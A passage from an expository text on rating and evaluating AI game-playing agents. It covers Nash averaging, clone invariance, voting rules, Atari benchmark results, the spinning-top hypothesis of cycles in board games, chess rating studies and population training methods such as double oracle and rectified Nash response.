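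Copying one agent can also make predictions about the others less accurate. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a clear order, in which A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. With one of each agent, Elo predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because the close matches against B now dominate the ratings.

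Duplicate entrants can appear without anyone cheating. A research group may train dozens of variants of one network, and no one can tell from their parameters whether two of them play alike. A rating method is clone-invariant if adding a clone leaves all existing ratings unchanged and gives the clone the same rating as the original. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones; without it, similar candidates can split a vote and change who wins. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists several fields where researchers discovered the property separately.

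### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a clone-invariant replacement for the plain average. It first computes an equilibrium mixture of the table, in which agent j has weight p(j). Agent i's Nash average is its expected payoff against that mixture:

n(i) = the sum of a(i, j) × p(j) over all j.

In the original cycle, the equilibrium puts one third on each agent, and all three Nash averages are zero. After C is copied, C and the copy have the same payoffs against every opponent, so every way of dividing C's third between them is also an equilibrium. The method chooses the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which is −1 times the sum of p(j) log p(j) and is larger when the weight is spread more evenly. Only one equilibrium has the highest entropy. If two different equilibria tied, a blend of them would also be an equilibrium, because the game is two-player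 and zero-sum, and the blend would have higher entropy than either, because blending two different mixtures gives more entropy than the average of their entropies.

The maximum-entropy equilibrium of the larger table puts weight 1/3 on A, 1/3 on B and 1/6 on each copy of C. A's Nash average is 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0, and the other agents' averages also remain zero.

This works for any table that had only one equilibrium before the copying. The 2018 paper states the result without that condition, but it can fail when there are several equilibria. Suppose A and B tie, A beats C by 1, and B beats C by 2. Every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium, and the one with the highest entropy puts one half on each, so C's Nash average is −1.5. Adding a copy of B changes the weights to one third each on A, B and the copy, and C's Nash average falls to −1.67. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of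 Large Language Models* (2025) traces this problem to entropy itself, because two copies of B count as two separate options, so maximising entropy gives B twice as much total weight as A.

Marris and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the ratings without first choosing a mixture. An agent's deviation rating is how much a player's expected payoff would change if the player abandoned the equilibrium and always used that agent. The algorithm makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes it, then repeats this for the remaining ratings. In the example, A and B are rated 0 and C is rated −2, however many copies of B there are. The method also works for games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum.

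### Turning tasks into opponents

Many evaluations have no matches between agents. Each agent attempts a set of tasks alone, and the table has agents as rows, tasks as columns and scores as entries. Duplicate tasks then cause the same trouble as duplicate agents. In another example from the 2018 paper, task 3b is a minor variant of task 3:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Task 3b | Average of four |
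|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.75 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.75 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

The extra task reverses the ranking. To apply Nash averaging, Balduzzi and colleagues treat the table as a zero-sum game between two imaginary players. One chooses a mixture of agents to maximize the expected score, and the other chooses a mixture of tasks to minimize it. An agent's Nash average is its expected score on the equilibrium mixture of tasks.

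With the first three tasks, the task player's equilibrium mixture is about 70% task 1 and 30% task 3, and the agent player's is about 61% A and 39% C. A and C both have a Nash average of 85.06, and B has 85.00. Adding task 3b changes none of these numbers. The agent player's mixture would average 85.27 on task 3b, above 85.06, so the task player has no reason to use it.

The example also shows two typical features of the method. The agents in the equilibrium mixture tie for first place, because if one scored higher than another, the agent player would gain by moving weight to it. And task 2 has no influence on the ratings, although A beats C on it by 19 points.

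### The Atari study

Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games that researchers use to test general learning programs. They took published scores for 20 agents on 54 games. Most were variants of DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen image, but the list included a human baseline and a player that pressed buttons at random. Because the scores came from several papers, some algorithms appeared more than once. Balduzzi's team rescaled each game's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1.

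Only five agents and five games had any weight in the equilibrium. The games were Double Dunk (0.318), Centipede (0.287), Private Eye (0.215), Asterix (0.133) and Montezuma's Revenge (0.047). The five agents, one of which was the human baseline, tied for first place with a Nash average of 0.354. The paper concluded that programs had not yet surpassed humans on Atari. It argued that programs seemed to have done so because the collection contained many games that suited them and few that tested specifically human skills.

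The tie is weak evidence that the human and the best programs were equally good, because any agents in the equilibrium mixture must tie. The human's presence in the mixture is more informative, because it means the human scored well on games where the programs did badly. Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge had the lowest average rescaled scores of the 54 games, both below 0.08 across the 20 agents.

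The conclusion about human performance is now out of date. Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. Marris and colleagues compiled a newer table of 20 agents that includes Agent57 and MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model. On Centipede, with scores scaled so that MuZero's is 1, Agent57 scored 0.355, the human 0.009 and Rainbow, one of the strongest agents at the time of the 2018 study, 0.005. The human ranked 18th by plain average over all the games, ahead of only DQN and the random player.

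The human does better in a three-player game that Marris and colleagues designed. Two players choose agents, and each receives its own agent's score minus the other's. The third chooses a task and receives the size of the difference. A task that every agent fails produces no difference, so the task player has no reason to choose it, whereas it would be the ideal choice in the two-player game. With deviation ratings, the human came seventh in the three-player game, while Agent57, MuZero and a version of R2D2 tied for first.

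### Why the equilibrium can jump

The weights in an equilibrium mixture can change abruptly when the results barely change. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this by adding a transitive component to a cycle. In the cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1 on the log-odds scale. In the transitive component, A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2. Adding t times the transitive component to the cycle makes A beat B and B beat C by 1 + t, and C beat A by 1 − 2t.

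As in the Go trio, each agent's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two for as long as the cycle lasts. The weights are therefore (1 + t)/3 for A, (1 − 2t)/3 for B and (1 + t)/3 for C. When t passes one half, A starts to beat C as well as B, and takes all the weight:

| t | A's win rate against C | Weights of A, B, C | Nash averages of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0, 0, 0 |
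| 0.25 | 38% | 0.417, 0.167, 0.417 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.49 | 49.5% | 0.497, 0.007, 0.497 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.51 | 50.5% | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |

Between the last two rows, A's win rate against C rises by one percentage point. C loses about half of the total weight, and B's Nash average falls from 0 to −1.51 even though B's own results hardly change. Detecting the difference between 49.5% and 50.5% in real matches would take many thousands of games, since the standard error is still half a percentage point after 10,000.

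At exactly one half, A and C tie, and every mixture from an even split between them to A alone is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium jumps from close to the even split just below one half to A alone just above it.

Payoffs against a fixed mixture are much more stable. They are weighted averages of table entries, so if no entry changes by more than δ, no payoff does either. Balduzzi and colleagues use this to prove that an equilibrium of the estimated table has a regret of at most δ in the true one. For example, an analyst who used the mixture for t = 0.49 when the true value was 0.51 would have a regret of 0.02. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that, for any zero-sum table, the sum of the two players' regrets changes by at most 2δ.

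A mixture computed from slightly wrong data is therefore still nearly unbeatable, but its weights may be far from the true equilibrium weights. The guarantee doesn't extend to Nash averages, as B's fall shows. Balduzzi and colleagues mention a smoothed equilibrium that changes gradually, but it isn't clone-invariant.

Near-copies can cause jumps too. Suppose the copy of C in the first example has a tiny advantage over C in their direct match and is otherwise identical. The copy then takes the whole third that the two had shared, and C's weight falls from 1/6 to zero. The ratings barely move here, but the proof of clone invariance no longer applies. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise existing clone guarantees for covering only perfect copies. They propose that a benchmark's designer define a distance between tasks, so that nearby tasks share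 weight and small changes to a task have small effects. Every task then keeps some weight, but the results depend on the designer's choice of distance.

### Criticisms of Nash averaging

Lanctot and colleagues note that without rescaling the scores, the task player would put all its weight on Skiing, where every agent's score is a large negative number. Rescaling each game to run from 0 to 1 prevents this, but it makes the gap between the best and worst agents count equally in every game. A new agent with a record score also shrinks the rescaled differences among the others, as MuZero did on Centipede.

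Lanctot and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on who enters. They applied Nash averaging to eight agents on 54 Atari games, then added a human and a random player:

| | Eight agents | With human and random player |
|---|---|---|
| Tied for first | Rainbow, A3C, distributional DQN, dueling network | Rainbow, A3C, distributional DQN, human |
| Nash average of those tied | 0.389 | 0.425 |
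| Games with weight | Assault 0.36, Boxing 0.29, Breakout 0.26, Venture 0.09 | Montezuma's Revenge 0.40, Breakout 0.39, Gopher 0.17, Asterix 0.03 |

Both times, four games determined the ratings and the other 50 had no weight. Breakout was the only game in both sets of four. Some of the change may come from rescaling, because the random player can set a new lowest score.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledged much of this in 2018. They called Nash "a harsh master" because it takes an adversarial view, and recommended the method for diverse sets of agents. Whether neglecting most tasks is a fault depends on the purpose of the rating. A Nash average measures performance on the least favourable mixture of tasks, which matters if an agent must cope with anything, but it is a poor estimate of performance on a typical game. Marris and colleagues defend the ties, arguing that when agents excel at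 different things, nobody can rank them without deciding which of those things matter more.

The objection about task weights is harder to answer. Someone who cares twice as much about one task can count it twice in a plain average, but Nash averaging ignores the repetition by design. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that their method takes this control away from the user. Lanctot and colleagues consider the control useful and reject invariance to copied tasks, but they keep invariance to copied agents.

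### Tasks as voters

Their alternative treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents by score. Only the order within a task matters, so scores on different tasks don't need a common scale. They illustrate it with five events. One ranks the agents A, B, C; one ranks them A, C, B; two rank them C, A, B; and one ranks them B, C, A. C finishes ahead of A in three events and ahead of B in three, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head-to-head. Elo nevertheless gives A and C the same rating, because A beats B in more events than C does. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) summarises further conflicts between Elo and Condorcet winners.

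Lanctot and colleagues favour a voting rule called maximal lotteries. It builds a table in which the entry for agents x and y is the number of tasks on which x ranks above y minus the number on which y ranks above x. It then finds an equilibrium mixture of that table, as Nash averaging does for a table of log-odds. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. Copying an agent doesn't affect the other agents' probabilities, but copying a task adds a vote, so evaluators can weight tasks as they like.

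Clones are also easier to recognise in rankings. Two agents count as clones if no third agent ranks between them on any task, even if their scores differ. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) creates clones of Atari agents by inserting each copy directly above or below the original in every ranking.

On the eight-agent Atari data, all nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried put Rainbow first, and it was also the Condorcet winner. Adding the human and the random player left the order of the original eight almost unchanged, although the human's position varied from rule to rule. The drawback of this stability is that rankings discard the size of every difference, so winning a game by one point counts as much as winning it by a million.

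Lanctot and colleagues also tested whether voting could predict new results. They used 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest. They repeatedly ranked the players using about 28,000 of the games, then used the rankings to predict the order of finish in the other 3,000. A rule that counts how many opponents each player beats head to head made the fewest errors and did significantly better than Elo. Another common rule, which awards points for each finishing position, did significantly worse than Elo. They didn't test maximal lotteries, which would need a table of about 2.8 billion entries for the 52,958 players.

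Voting gives every task equal weight unless the evaluator decides otherwise, so Rainbow's win could still depend on which games are in the collection. *Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by bringing back the task player. Each player still chooses a mixture, but a voting rule determines its best response, so the method needs only rankings or grades, not numerical payoffs. In the paper's Atari experiment, each agent received one of four grades on each game according to its quartile. Rainbow was the strongest agent even when the task player chose the games adversarially. The grades still depend on which agents take part. The equilibria can also be harder to compute, because a zero-sum game may stop being zero-sum once votes replace the payoffs.

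## Small board games with a thousand programs each: where cycles lie along the scale of skill

The cycle between Zen and two weaker versions of AlphaGo stopped affecting the equilibrium once full AlphaGo was added to the table, because full AlphaGo beat all three. Czarnecki and colleagues propose that, similarly, in the games people like to play, cycles are common among strategies of middling skill and rare among the best and the worst. They compare the underlying game to a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents how much cycling there is among strategies of that skill.

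Czarnecki and colleagues argue that for a game to be worth playing, people who practise need to improve and start beating people who don't, which requires a strong transitive component. A game is also more interesting if several styles do about equally well overall but have strengths and weaknesses against one another, as chess openings do, and this produces cycles. The researchers expect style to matter less as players improve, so the spinning top narrows towards its upper end. It also narrows towards its lower end, because strategies that lose to everything are as rare as strategies that beat everything. Czarnecki and colleagues call games with this shape Games of Skill.

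For many board games, theory already guarantees the two tips. When both players see the whole position and chance plays no part, each seat has a perfect strategy, which secures the best result the seat can force. A program that plays perfectly from both seats at least breaks even over a pair of games against any opponent, so nothing beats it and it can't belong to a cycle. Reversing the goal gives a perfect loser, which never comes out ahead of anyone and so can't belong to a cycle either. The hypothesis also predicts that cycles thin out gradually toward these extremes. A program can be far stronger than any human without being perfect, and the Go program KataGo, discussed below, is part of a cycle.

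### Cycles made to order

The paper's main theorem concerns the thick middle of the top. Its proof treats the early moves of a game as a channel for messages. A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through its choice of moves before reaching a position where a win or a loss is no longer possible. Take any table of wins, draws and losses with 2^n rows, rounded down to a whole number. The theorem states that the underlying game contains a set of strategies with exactly those results. The proof constructs them as follows:

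1. Each strategy has a number, which it encodes in its opening moves.
2. It decodes its opponent's number from the opponent's opening moves.
3. It looks up the pair in the chosen table, a copy of which is built into every strategy.
4. Both players then steer the game to the listed result, and the one due to lose cooperates.

If the chosen table is one long cycle, the game contains a cycle of 2^n strategies. For Tic-Tac-Toe, an algorithm that works through the whole game tree gives n = 5.58. Since 2^5.58 is just under 48, for any table of 47 strategies, the game has a set of 47 strategies that produces it.

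Go is too large for that algorithm, but a simple scheme gives a lower bound. Black and White each fill the 180 points of one half of the board and leave the centre empty. Each player can place its stones in any of 180! orders, so the order can encode about 1,094 bits. Black then either resigns or plays in the centre, which captures all the white stones. Czarnecki and colleagues round this down to 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, or about 10^301. In video games such as StarCraft, two agents could meet and exchange one bit with each tiny movement, which gives 36,000 bits in ten minutes at 60 movements a second.

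The theorem shows very little about trained agents. An agent that learns to win has no reason to announce its identity or lose on request, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to play this way. The theorem also covers every possible table, including one that ranks 2^1000 strategies in a strict order, so it doesn't show that cycles are more common than orderings at any level of skill. The proof doesn't specify what these strategies do against an opponent that ignores the code, so the claim that they belong in the middle of the spinning top is plausible but not part of the theorem.

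Czarnecki and colleagues also computed the bound, without sampling, for Tic-Tac-Toe strategies that search a fixed number of moves ahead. It drops quickly as the search gets deeper, which fits the hypothesis. But a lower bound can drop while the actual cycles stay just as long. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, neither player can send a message before the result is settled, so n is 0 and the theorem guarantees only a table of one strategy, although the game has a cycle of three.

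### Two thousand programs for each game

To look for the shape in real games, Czarnecki and colleagues built payoff tables for eight small board games:

- Tic-Tac-Toe, and a version in which completing a line loses
- Connect Four
- Hex, in which players race to connect opposite sides, on a 3×3 board
- Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards
- Quoridor, in which players race across the board and build walls in each other's way, on 3×3 and 4×4 boards

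A ninth table, from StarCraft, came from agents trained for another purpose. Even Tic-Tac-Toe has about 10^567 strategies that behave differently, so the tables could include only a tiny sample. For each game, the sample started with 2,000 programs:

| Type of program | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Searches ahead for a win, and moves at random if the search doesn't reach the end of the game | 0 to 9 moves ahead, 50 random seeds | 500 |
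| The same, but counts unfinished lines of play as draws | 1 to 9 moves ahead, 50 seeds | 450 |
| Both of the above with the goal of losing | 1 to 9 moves ahead, 50 seeds | 900 |
| Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by simulating how the game might continue | 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations, 50 seeds | 150 |

The seed fixes a program's random choices, so it always responds to the same moves in the same way. Two games, one from each seat, therefore give the exact payoff for a pair of programs, and the empirical game is identical to the restricted game. Czarnecki and colleagues deleted programs whose results duplicated another's, which left about 1,000 per game.

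They measured the width of the top in two ways. One was to count cycles of three agents. Let M be a table with 1 wherever the row agent beats the column agent and 0 everywhere else. The i-th diagonal entry of M × M × M is the sum of M(i, j) × M(j, k) × M(k, i) over all j and k, so it equals the number of three-agent cycles that pass through agent i.

Finding the longest cycle in a large table is computationally intractable. The paper counts only cycles of three because higher powers of M also count loops that visit the same agent twice. But two agents can't both beat each other, so the shortest such loop has length six, made of two cycles of three that share an agent. The method would therefore also count cycles of four and five correctly.

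### Nash clusters and relative population performance

The other measure was Nash clustering. It computes the maximum-entropy equilibrium of the table, puts every agent with positive weight into the first cluster, removes those agents, and repeats the procedure on the rest. A cluster's position in the sequence indicates its skill, and the number of agents in it is the width of the top at that level. A made-up table of six agents shows how it works:

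| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.1 |
| D | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| E | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| F | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

A beats everyone and forms the first cluster alone. Among the rest, B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, all by the same margin, so an equal mixture of the three breaks even against each of them. E and F both average −1/6 against that mixture, so they get no weight, and the second cluster is B, C and D. E and F tie with each other, so the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives each half the weight, and they form the third cluster. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 2.

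Balduzzi and colleagues introduced relative population performance in 2019 to compare two groups of agents. The first player may mix only agents from the first group, the second player may mix only agents from the second, and the measure is the first player's expected payoff when both use equilibrium mixtures. In the example, no member of the second cluster beats both E and F, because B loses to F, C loses to E, and D ties with both. But an equal mixture of B and C averages (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 against either E or F. An equal mixture of E and F prevents the other player from doing better, so the second cluster's relative population performance against the third is 0.25.

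Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this number is never negative for an earlier cluster against a later one. The order applies only to whole clusters. E and F are in the last cluster, but E beats C and F beats B.

Cluster sizes and cycle counts don't always match. The example has two cycles of three. One is the second cluster itself, and the other crosses two clusters (B beats C, C beats F and F beats B). The third cluster has two members only because they tie. No cycle of three passes through E, but E is part of a cycle of four, in which B beats E, E beats C, C beats F and F beats B.

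In all eight board games, the clusters were largest among programs of medium strength and shrank towards both ends. The strongest cluster in 3×3 Go still contained several programs, which Czarnecki and colleagues interpret as a sign that some diversity of style is needed even at the top. But programs that tie with one another would also form a large cluster, and in a game without chance or hidden information, a player needs only one perfect strategy.

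For contrast, they analysed some games that they didn't expect to have the shape. In Blotto, two players secretly divide 10 units among 5 fields, and the player with more units on a field wins it. The table included all 1,001 ways to divide the units. The clusters kept growing as strength increased, because a strong player must mix many divisions to be unpredictable. Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards, looked similar. The other contrasting cases were the disc game, which is fully cyclic, and a table generated from Elo's formula, which has no cycles.

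Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that games designed for theorists may pose different problems from the games people play. Hidden information could also explain the results. Both players see everything in all eight board games, whereas Blotto hides the opponent's choice and Kuhn poker hides the opponent's card. Full-scale poker, one of the most popular games in the world, also hides cards.

### How large a training population must be

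The hypothesis has a practical consequence for training a learner whose only aim is to beat the agents in its current training population. In the six-agent example, if the population is C alone, the learner could produce E, which beats C but belongs to a lower cluster. If the population is B, C and D, only A beats them all. Czarnecki and colleagues prove more generally that when a population contains a whole Nash cluster, any agent that beats every member comes from a higher cluster.

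They tested the idea by simulating training inside their payoff tables. A population starts with the k weakest agents. At each step, an agent that beats the current population on average replaces the oldest member. If several agents qualify, the weakest of them joins, so that the simulation doesn't overstate how easy progress is.

In the six-agent example, a population of one that starts with E moves to B, F, C and back to E, and never reaches A. A population of three that starts with D, E and F reaches A after three or four replacements, whichever member is oldest. With a population of two, the outcome depends on how the simulation breaks ties.

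The large tables behaved in much the same way. Small populations cycled, and larger ones got further before they started cycling. Above a critical size, the population reached the best agents in almost all the experiments. No population was large enough to stop the cycling in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in the Elo game.

These simulations are easier than real training in one important respect, because the best agent is already in the table and the procedure only has to select it. In real training, a neural network has to discover each new strategy, and it may find one that beats its training partners through a trick that no agent in the table uses. The critical size is hard to know in advance, because measuring the widest part of the top would require exploring the entire game.

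Czarnecki and colleagues nevertheless use the spinning-top shape to interpret well-known systems. They suggest that agents that start by imitating humans, or that search ahead, begin higher up the top, where they meet fewer cycles and can use simpler training, such as playing against themselves. This interpretation assumes the hypothesis, so it isn't evidence for it.

### How much of the shape comes from the sample

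The choice of programs alone could produce much of the shape. Of the 2,000 programs, 900 played to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues added them to make the lower tip visible, so the tip is weak evidence of how people or trained agents play.

The method also tends to produce fewer distinct programs at the extremes. Tic-Tac-Toe and 3×3 Hex last at most nine moves, so a program that searches nine moves ahead always reaches the end of the game and never uses its random seed. All 50 seeds should therefore give the same program, leaving only one after duplicates are deleted. A program that searches one or two moves ahead makes many random moves, so its 50 seeds can give 50 different programs.

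The top of the full game of Tic-Tac-Toe would look different. The game has many perfect strategies, which differ in how well they punish mistakes. None of them loses, so they all tie with one another, and the maximum-entropy rule would put them all in the first cluster. The top would then be wide when measured by cluster size, but would still narrow to a point when measured by cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues note that the rule can make the top heavier than other equilibria would, but they chose it because it gives a unique answer.

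Random moves can also create cycles in the middle of the skill scale. If two programs play mostly at random, their seeds determine who wins, but the result is otherwise as arbitrary as a coin toss. Three coin tosses make a cycle among three programs with probability 1/4. Fifty equally strong programs form 19,600 trios. With no draws, about 4,900 of those trios would be cycles, even if no program had a recognisable style.

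An artificial game from the same paper illustrates this. In the random Game of Skill, agent i has a skill s(i), and its payoff against agent j is

s(i) − s(j) + noise(i, j).

Skill and noise are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and about 0.71. Each pair of agents has its own fixed noise. The less skilled agent wins about 8% of pairings when the difference in skill is 1, and about 0.2% when it is 2, so cycles occur mainly among agents of similar skill. In a population of 1,000, about 380 agents are within half a standard deviation of the average, but only about 21 are between two and three standard deviations above it. The middle therefore has far more opportunities for cycles, and the table has the shape of a spinning top.

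Czarnecki and colleagues offer this game as a simple model of a Game of Skill. The game also weakens the inference from shape to styles of play, because a crowded middle and arbitrary results between similar agents are enough to produce the same shape. The smooth curves drawn through the cluster sizes add no evidence either way, since they come from a family of curves with a single peak or trough and would show one hump even if the data had two.

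The parity game needs no sampling. Players take turns to flip a bit, leave it alone, or end the game by naming its value, and a player who names it correctly wins. With three turns each, there are only 161 strategies, and the table includes them all. It has the spinning-top shape, with clusters of up to 40 strategies, although the theorem guarantees only a table of four. An underlying game can therefore have the shape, but Czarnecki and colleagues designed this one as an example of it.

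### Maps of games from their response graphs

Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, looked for structure without fitting a particular shape. They turned each payoff table into a response graph, in which every agent is a point and an arrow leads from the loser of each pairing to the winner. They then used a method called α-Rank, which models a population that moves along the arrows and very rarely against them, and scores each agent by the share of time the population spends there. If one agent dominates, the population spends nearly all its time at that agent, whereas in a cycle it divides its time among several.

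To compare games of different sizes, they measured how evenly the α-Rank scores were spread, how many cycles of three the game contained, and how the arrows were distributed among the agents. They divided each measure by its largest possible value for a table of the same size, then reduced the results to two coordinates to place each game on a map.

Cycles made the games harder to solve. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied double oracle, an algorithm that starts with one random strategy and keeps adding best responses until it reaches an equilibrium. Games with more cycles of three and more evenly spread scores took more rounds relative to the size of the table.

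The graph for the seven versions of AlphaGo, with Zen excluded, has no cycles, while the graph for the sampled programs on 3×3 Go is strongly cyclic. Omidshafiei and colleagues explain that the AlphaGo table covers agents trained to win, whereas the sampled programs are meant to represent the game itself. The two boards also differ greatly in size, which may account for some of the difference in cycles.

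Hex, Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four and the versions of them in which the aim is to lose are close together on the map. The random Game of Skill is in a separate group with the StarCraft table and an Elo table with added noise. In that group, the number of cycles an agent belongs to correlates strongly with its strength, unlike in Hex. This suggests that the board games aren't simply normally distributed skill plus independent noise. There is also no settled test for whether a game counts as a Game of Skill. Omidshafiei and colleagues list the noisy Elo table among the earlier paper's Games of Skill, but noisy Elo tables appear in that paper's appendix as examples of games without the shape.

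The map may group the board games together partly because their tables all came from the same collection of search programs. The tables for StarCraft, the random games and Blotto came from other sources.

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested its stability by deleting a random half of each population, ten times per game. The main groups remained, although highly cyclic games such as Blotto moved somewhat. But a random half of the programs has the same mix of search depths and goals as the whole, so this test can't detect a bias in the mix. They also added 100 random mixtures of agents to each table. The main groups again remained, though Blotto moved towards rock-paper-scissors.

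### Human players grouped by rating

Search programs may not play like people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used human games in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*. They drew on over a billion records from two online chess sites, Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games per month. They grouped players into narrow bands by Elo rating and treated each band as a single strategy. The payoff between two bands was the average result of games between their members, with both colour assignments weighted equally.

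Both the Nash clusters and the number of three-band cycles peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players are also rated. The peak appeared in every year of Lichess data from 2013 to 2020 and in the FICS data for 2019. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the cycles help explain why many players get stuck in this range, since a player must learn to handle many counter-strategies to improve. They also repeated the population simulation, which reached the strongest bands when the starting population had 50 or more members.

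A rating band represents a strategy poorly, however. It contains thousands of people with different openings and styles, and averaging their results hides the differences that are supposed to cause cycles. The averages mostly reflect the difference in rating, which is tiny for neighbouring bands. Elo's formula predicts that a player with a ten-point advantage will score 51.4%, and distinguishing that from 50% takes nearly 5,000 games. With fewer games, chance can easily reverse the result and make a cycle appear.

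The treatment of missing data also biases the result in the same direction. When two bands had no games between them for one assignment of colours, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with Elo's prediction. These gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings, where players are scarce. Elo's predictions can't form a cycle, so filling the gaps suppresses cycles at the extremes and leaves them possible where most of the games are. A peak produced by this procedure would recur each year, so a better test would be whether the same trios of bands form cycles in separate samples of games.

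*JiangJun* (2023) applied a similar analysis to human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and again found the largest clusters at middling ratings. It describes this as verifying the hypothesis, but it also groups players by rating and so has the same problem of treating different people as one strategy. The transitive result that Bertrand and colleagues obtained for online chess fits the hypothesis at high levels of skill, but it doesn't test the middle levels because their data came from strong players.

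Simulated players can be used to check such measurements because their true win rates are known. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) simulates three players of rock-paper-scissors. Each plays its own favourite sign with probability t and otherwise chooses at random from all three. The true margin in each pairing is t², so the cycle is complete at t = 1, has a margin of 0.01 at t = 0.1, and disappears at t = 0. The measured intransitivity approached the true value as the number of games grew, and the more cyclic games needed more data. The same test on simulated chess players whose results follow Elo's formula exactly would show how much of the peak between 1300 and 1700 appears when there are no real cycles.

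## The AlphaStar league: a population trained against its own payoff table

One of the nine tables in which Czarnecki and colleagues found the spinning-top shape came from StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Its 900 or so agents are versions of AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the highest league of human players in 2019. They came out of training rather than being chosen to represent the game. After the first few, each trained to beat agents already in the table, so the order in which they appeared affects the results.

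AlphaStar's training is related to policy-space response oracles, a method that repeatedly computes a mixture of existing agents from the current payoff table, trains a new agent against opponents drawn from that mixture, and adds the new agent to the table.

### The loop in rock-paper-scissors

In each round, the opponents stay fixed while the new agent learns. This makes them part of its environment, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train it.

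The loop usually starts with an agent that moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors that agent is already an equilibrium, so this example starts with an agent that always throws rock. The table has one cell, the mixture is all rock, and the learner learns to throw paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the two-agent table puts all its weight on paper, and the second round trains against paper and adds scissors. The equilibrium of the three-agent table is one third of each, nothing earns more than zero against it, and the loop stops. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gives rock-paper-scissors as an example of the worst case, in which the loop has to add every strategy in the game.

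Different ways of computing the mixture turn the loop into different well-known algorithms. Putting all the weight on the newest agent gives self-play, which here cycles through rock, paper and scissors forever. Equal weights give fictitious play. After the first round, its mixture is half rock and half paper. Paper earns 1/2 against that mixture and scissors earns 0, so the second round produces another paper. The learner doesn't produce scissors until the third or fourth round, depending on how it breaks a tie. Using the equilibrium, as in the example, gives the double oracle algorithm.

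Double oracle was faster here, but according to the 2017 paper, the agents it trains may generalise poorly. An agent that trains only against the equilibrium mixture never meets opponents that have zero weight in it, so it may not learn how to play against them. The paper addresses this by giving every agent at least a small share of the mixture.

### Training on opponents the agent already beats

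Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out another problem in 2019. Once some mixture of the population is an equilibrium of the underlying game, no new agent can beat that mixture, so training against it produces nothing new, even though there may still be a lot to learn. For example, two sets of three agents might each form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, where every agent beats the next in 60% of games in the weak set and in all games in the strong set. An equal mixture of either set breaks even against any opponent, so the relative population performance of the two sets is zero. But the strong version of paper beats an opponent that always throws rock far more often than the weak version does.

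To capture the difference, they define the effective diversity of a population. If p is the maximum-entropy equilibrium mixture of its table, the effective diversity is

d = the sum of max(a(i, j), 0) × p(i) × p(j) over all i and j.

Effective diversity counts only winning margins, and only those between agents that have weight in the equilibrium. On the scale of win rate minus one half, the weak cycle has a diversity of 3 × 0.1 × 1/9 = 0.033 and the strong cycle has 0.167. A population of Zen and the value-only and policy-only versions of AlphaGo has 0.047. Adding full AlphaGo reduces this to zero because full AlphaGo takes all the equilibrium weight, so a population can contain many different styles and have no effective diversity.

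Their new algorithm, rectified Nash response, is designed to increase this number. Every agent with weight in the equilibrium gets a successor, which trains only against opponents that the agent already beats or ties, in proportion to those opponents' weights. Training agents against opponents that beat them would make the agents more alike. For example, rock would learn to beat paper by becoming more like scissors.

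In the disc game, three agents evenly spaced around the centre form a triangle. The direction that most improves an agent's result against the opponent it beats is 30 degrees from straight outward, so training on strengths enlarges the triangle. Against the opponent it loses to, the best direction is 150 degrees from outward, which is mostly inward, so training on weaknesses shrinks the triangle.

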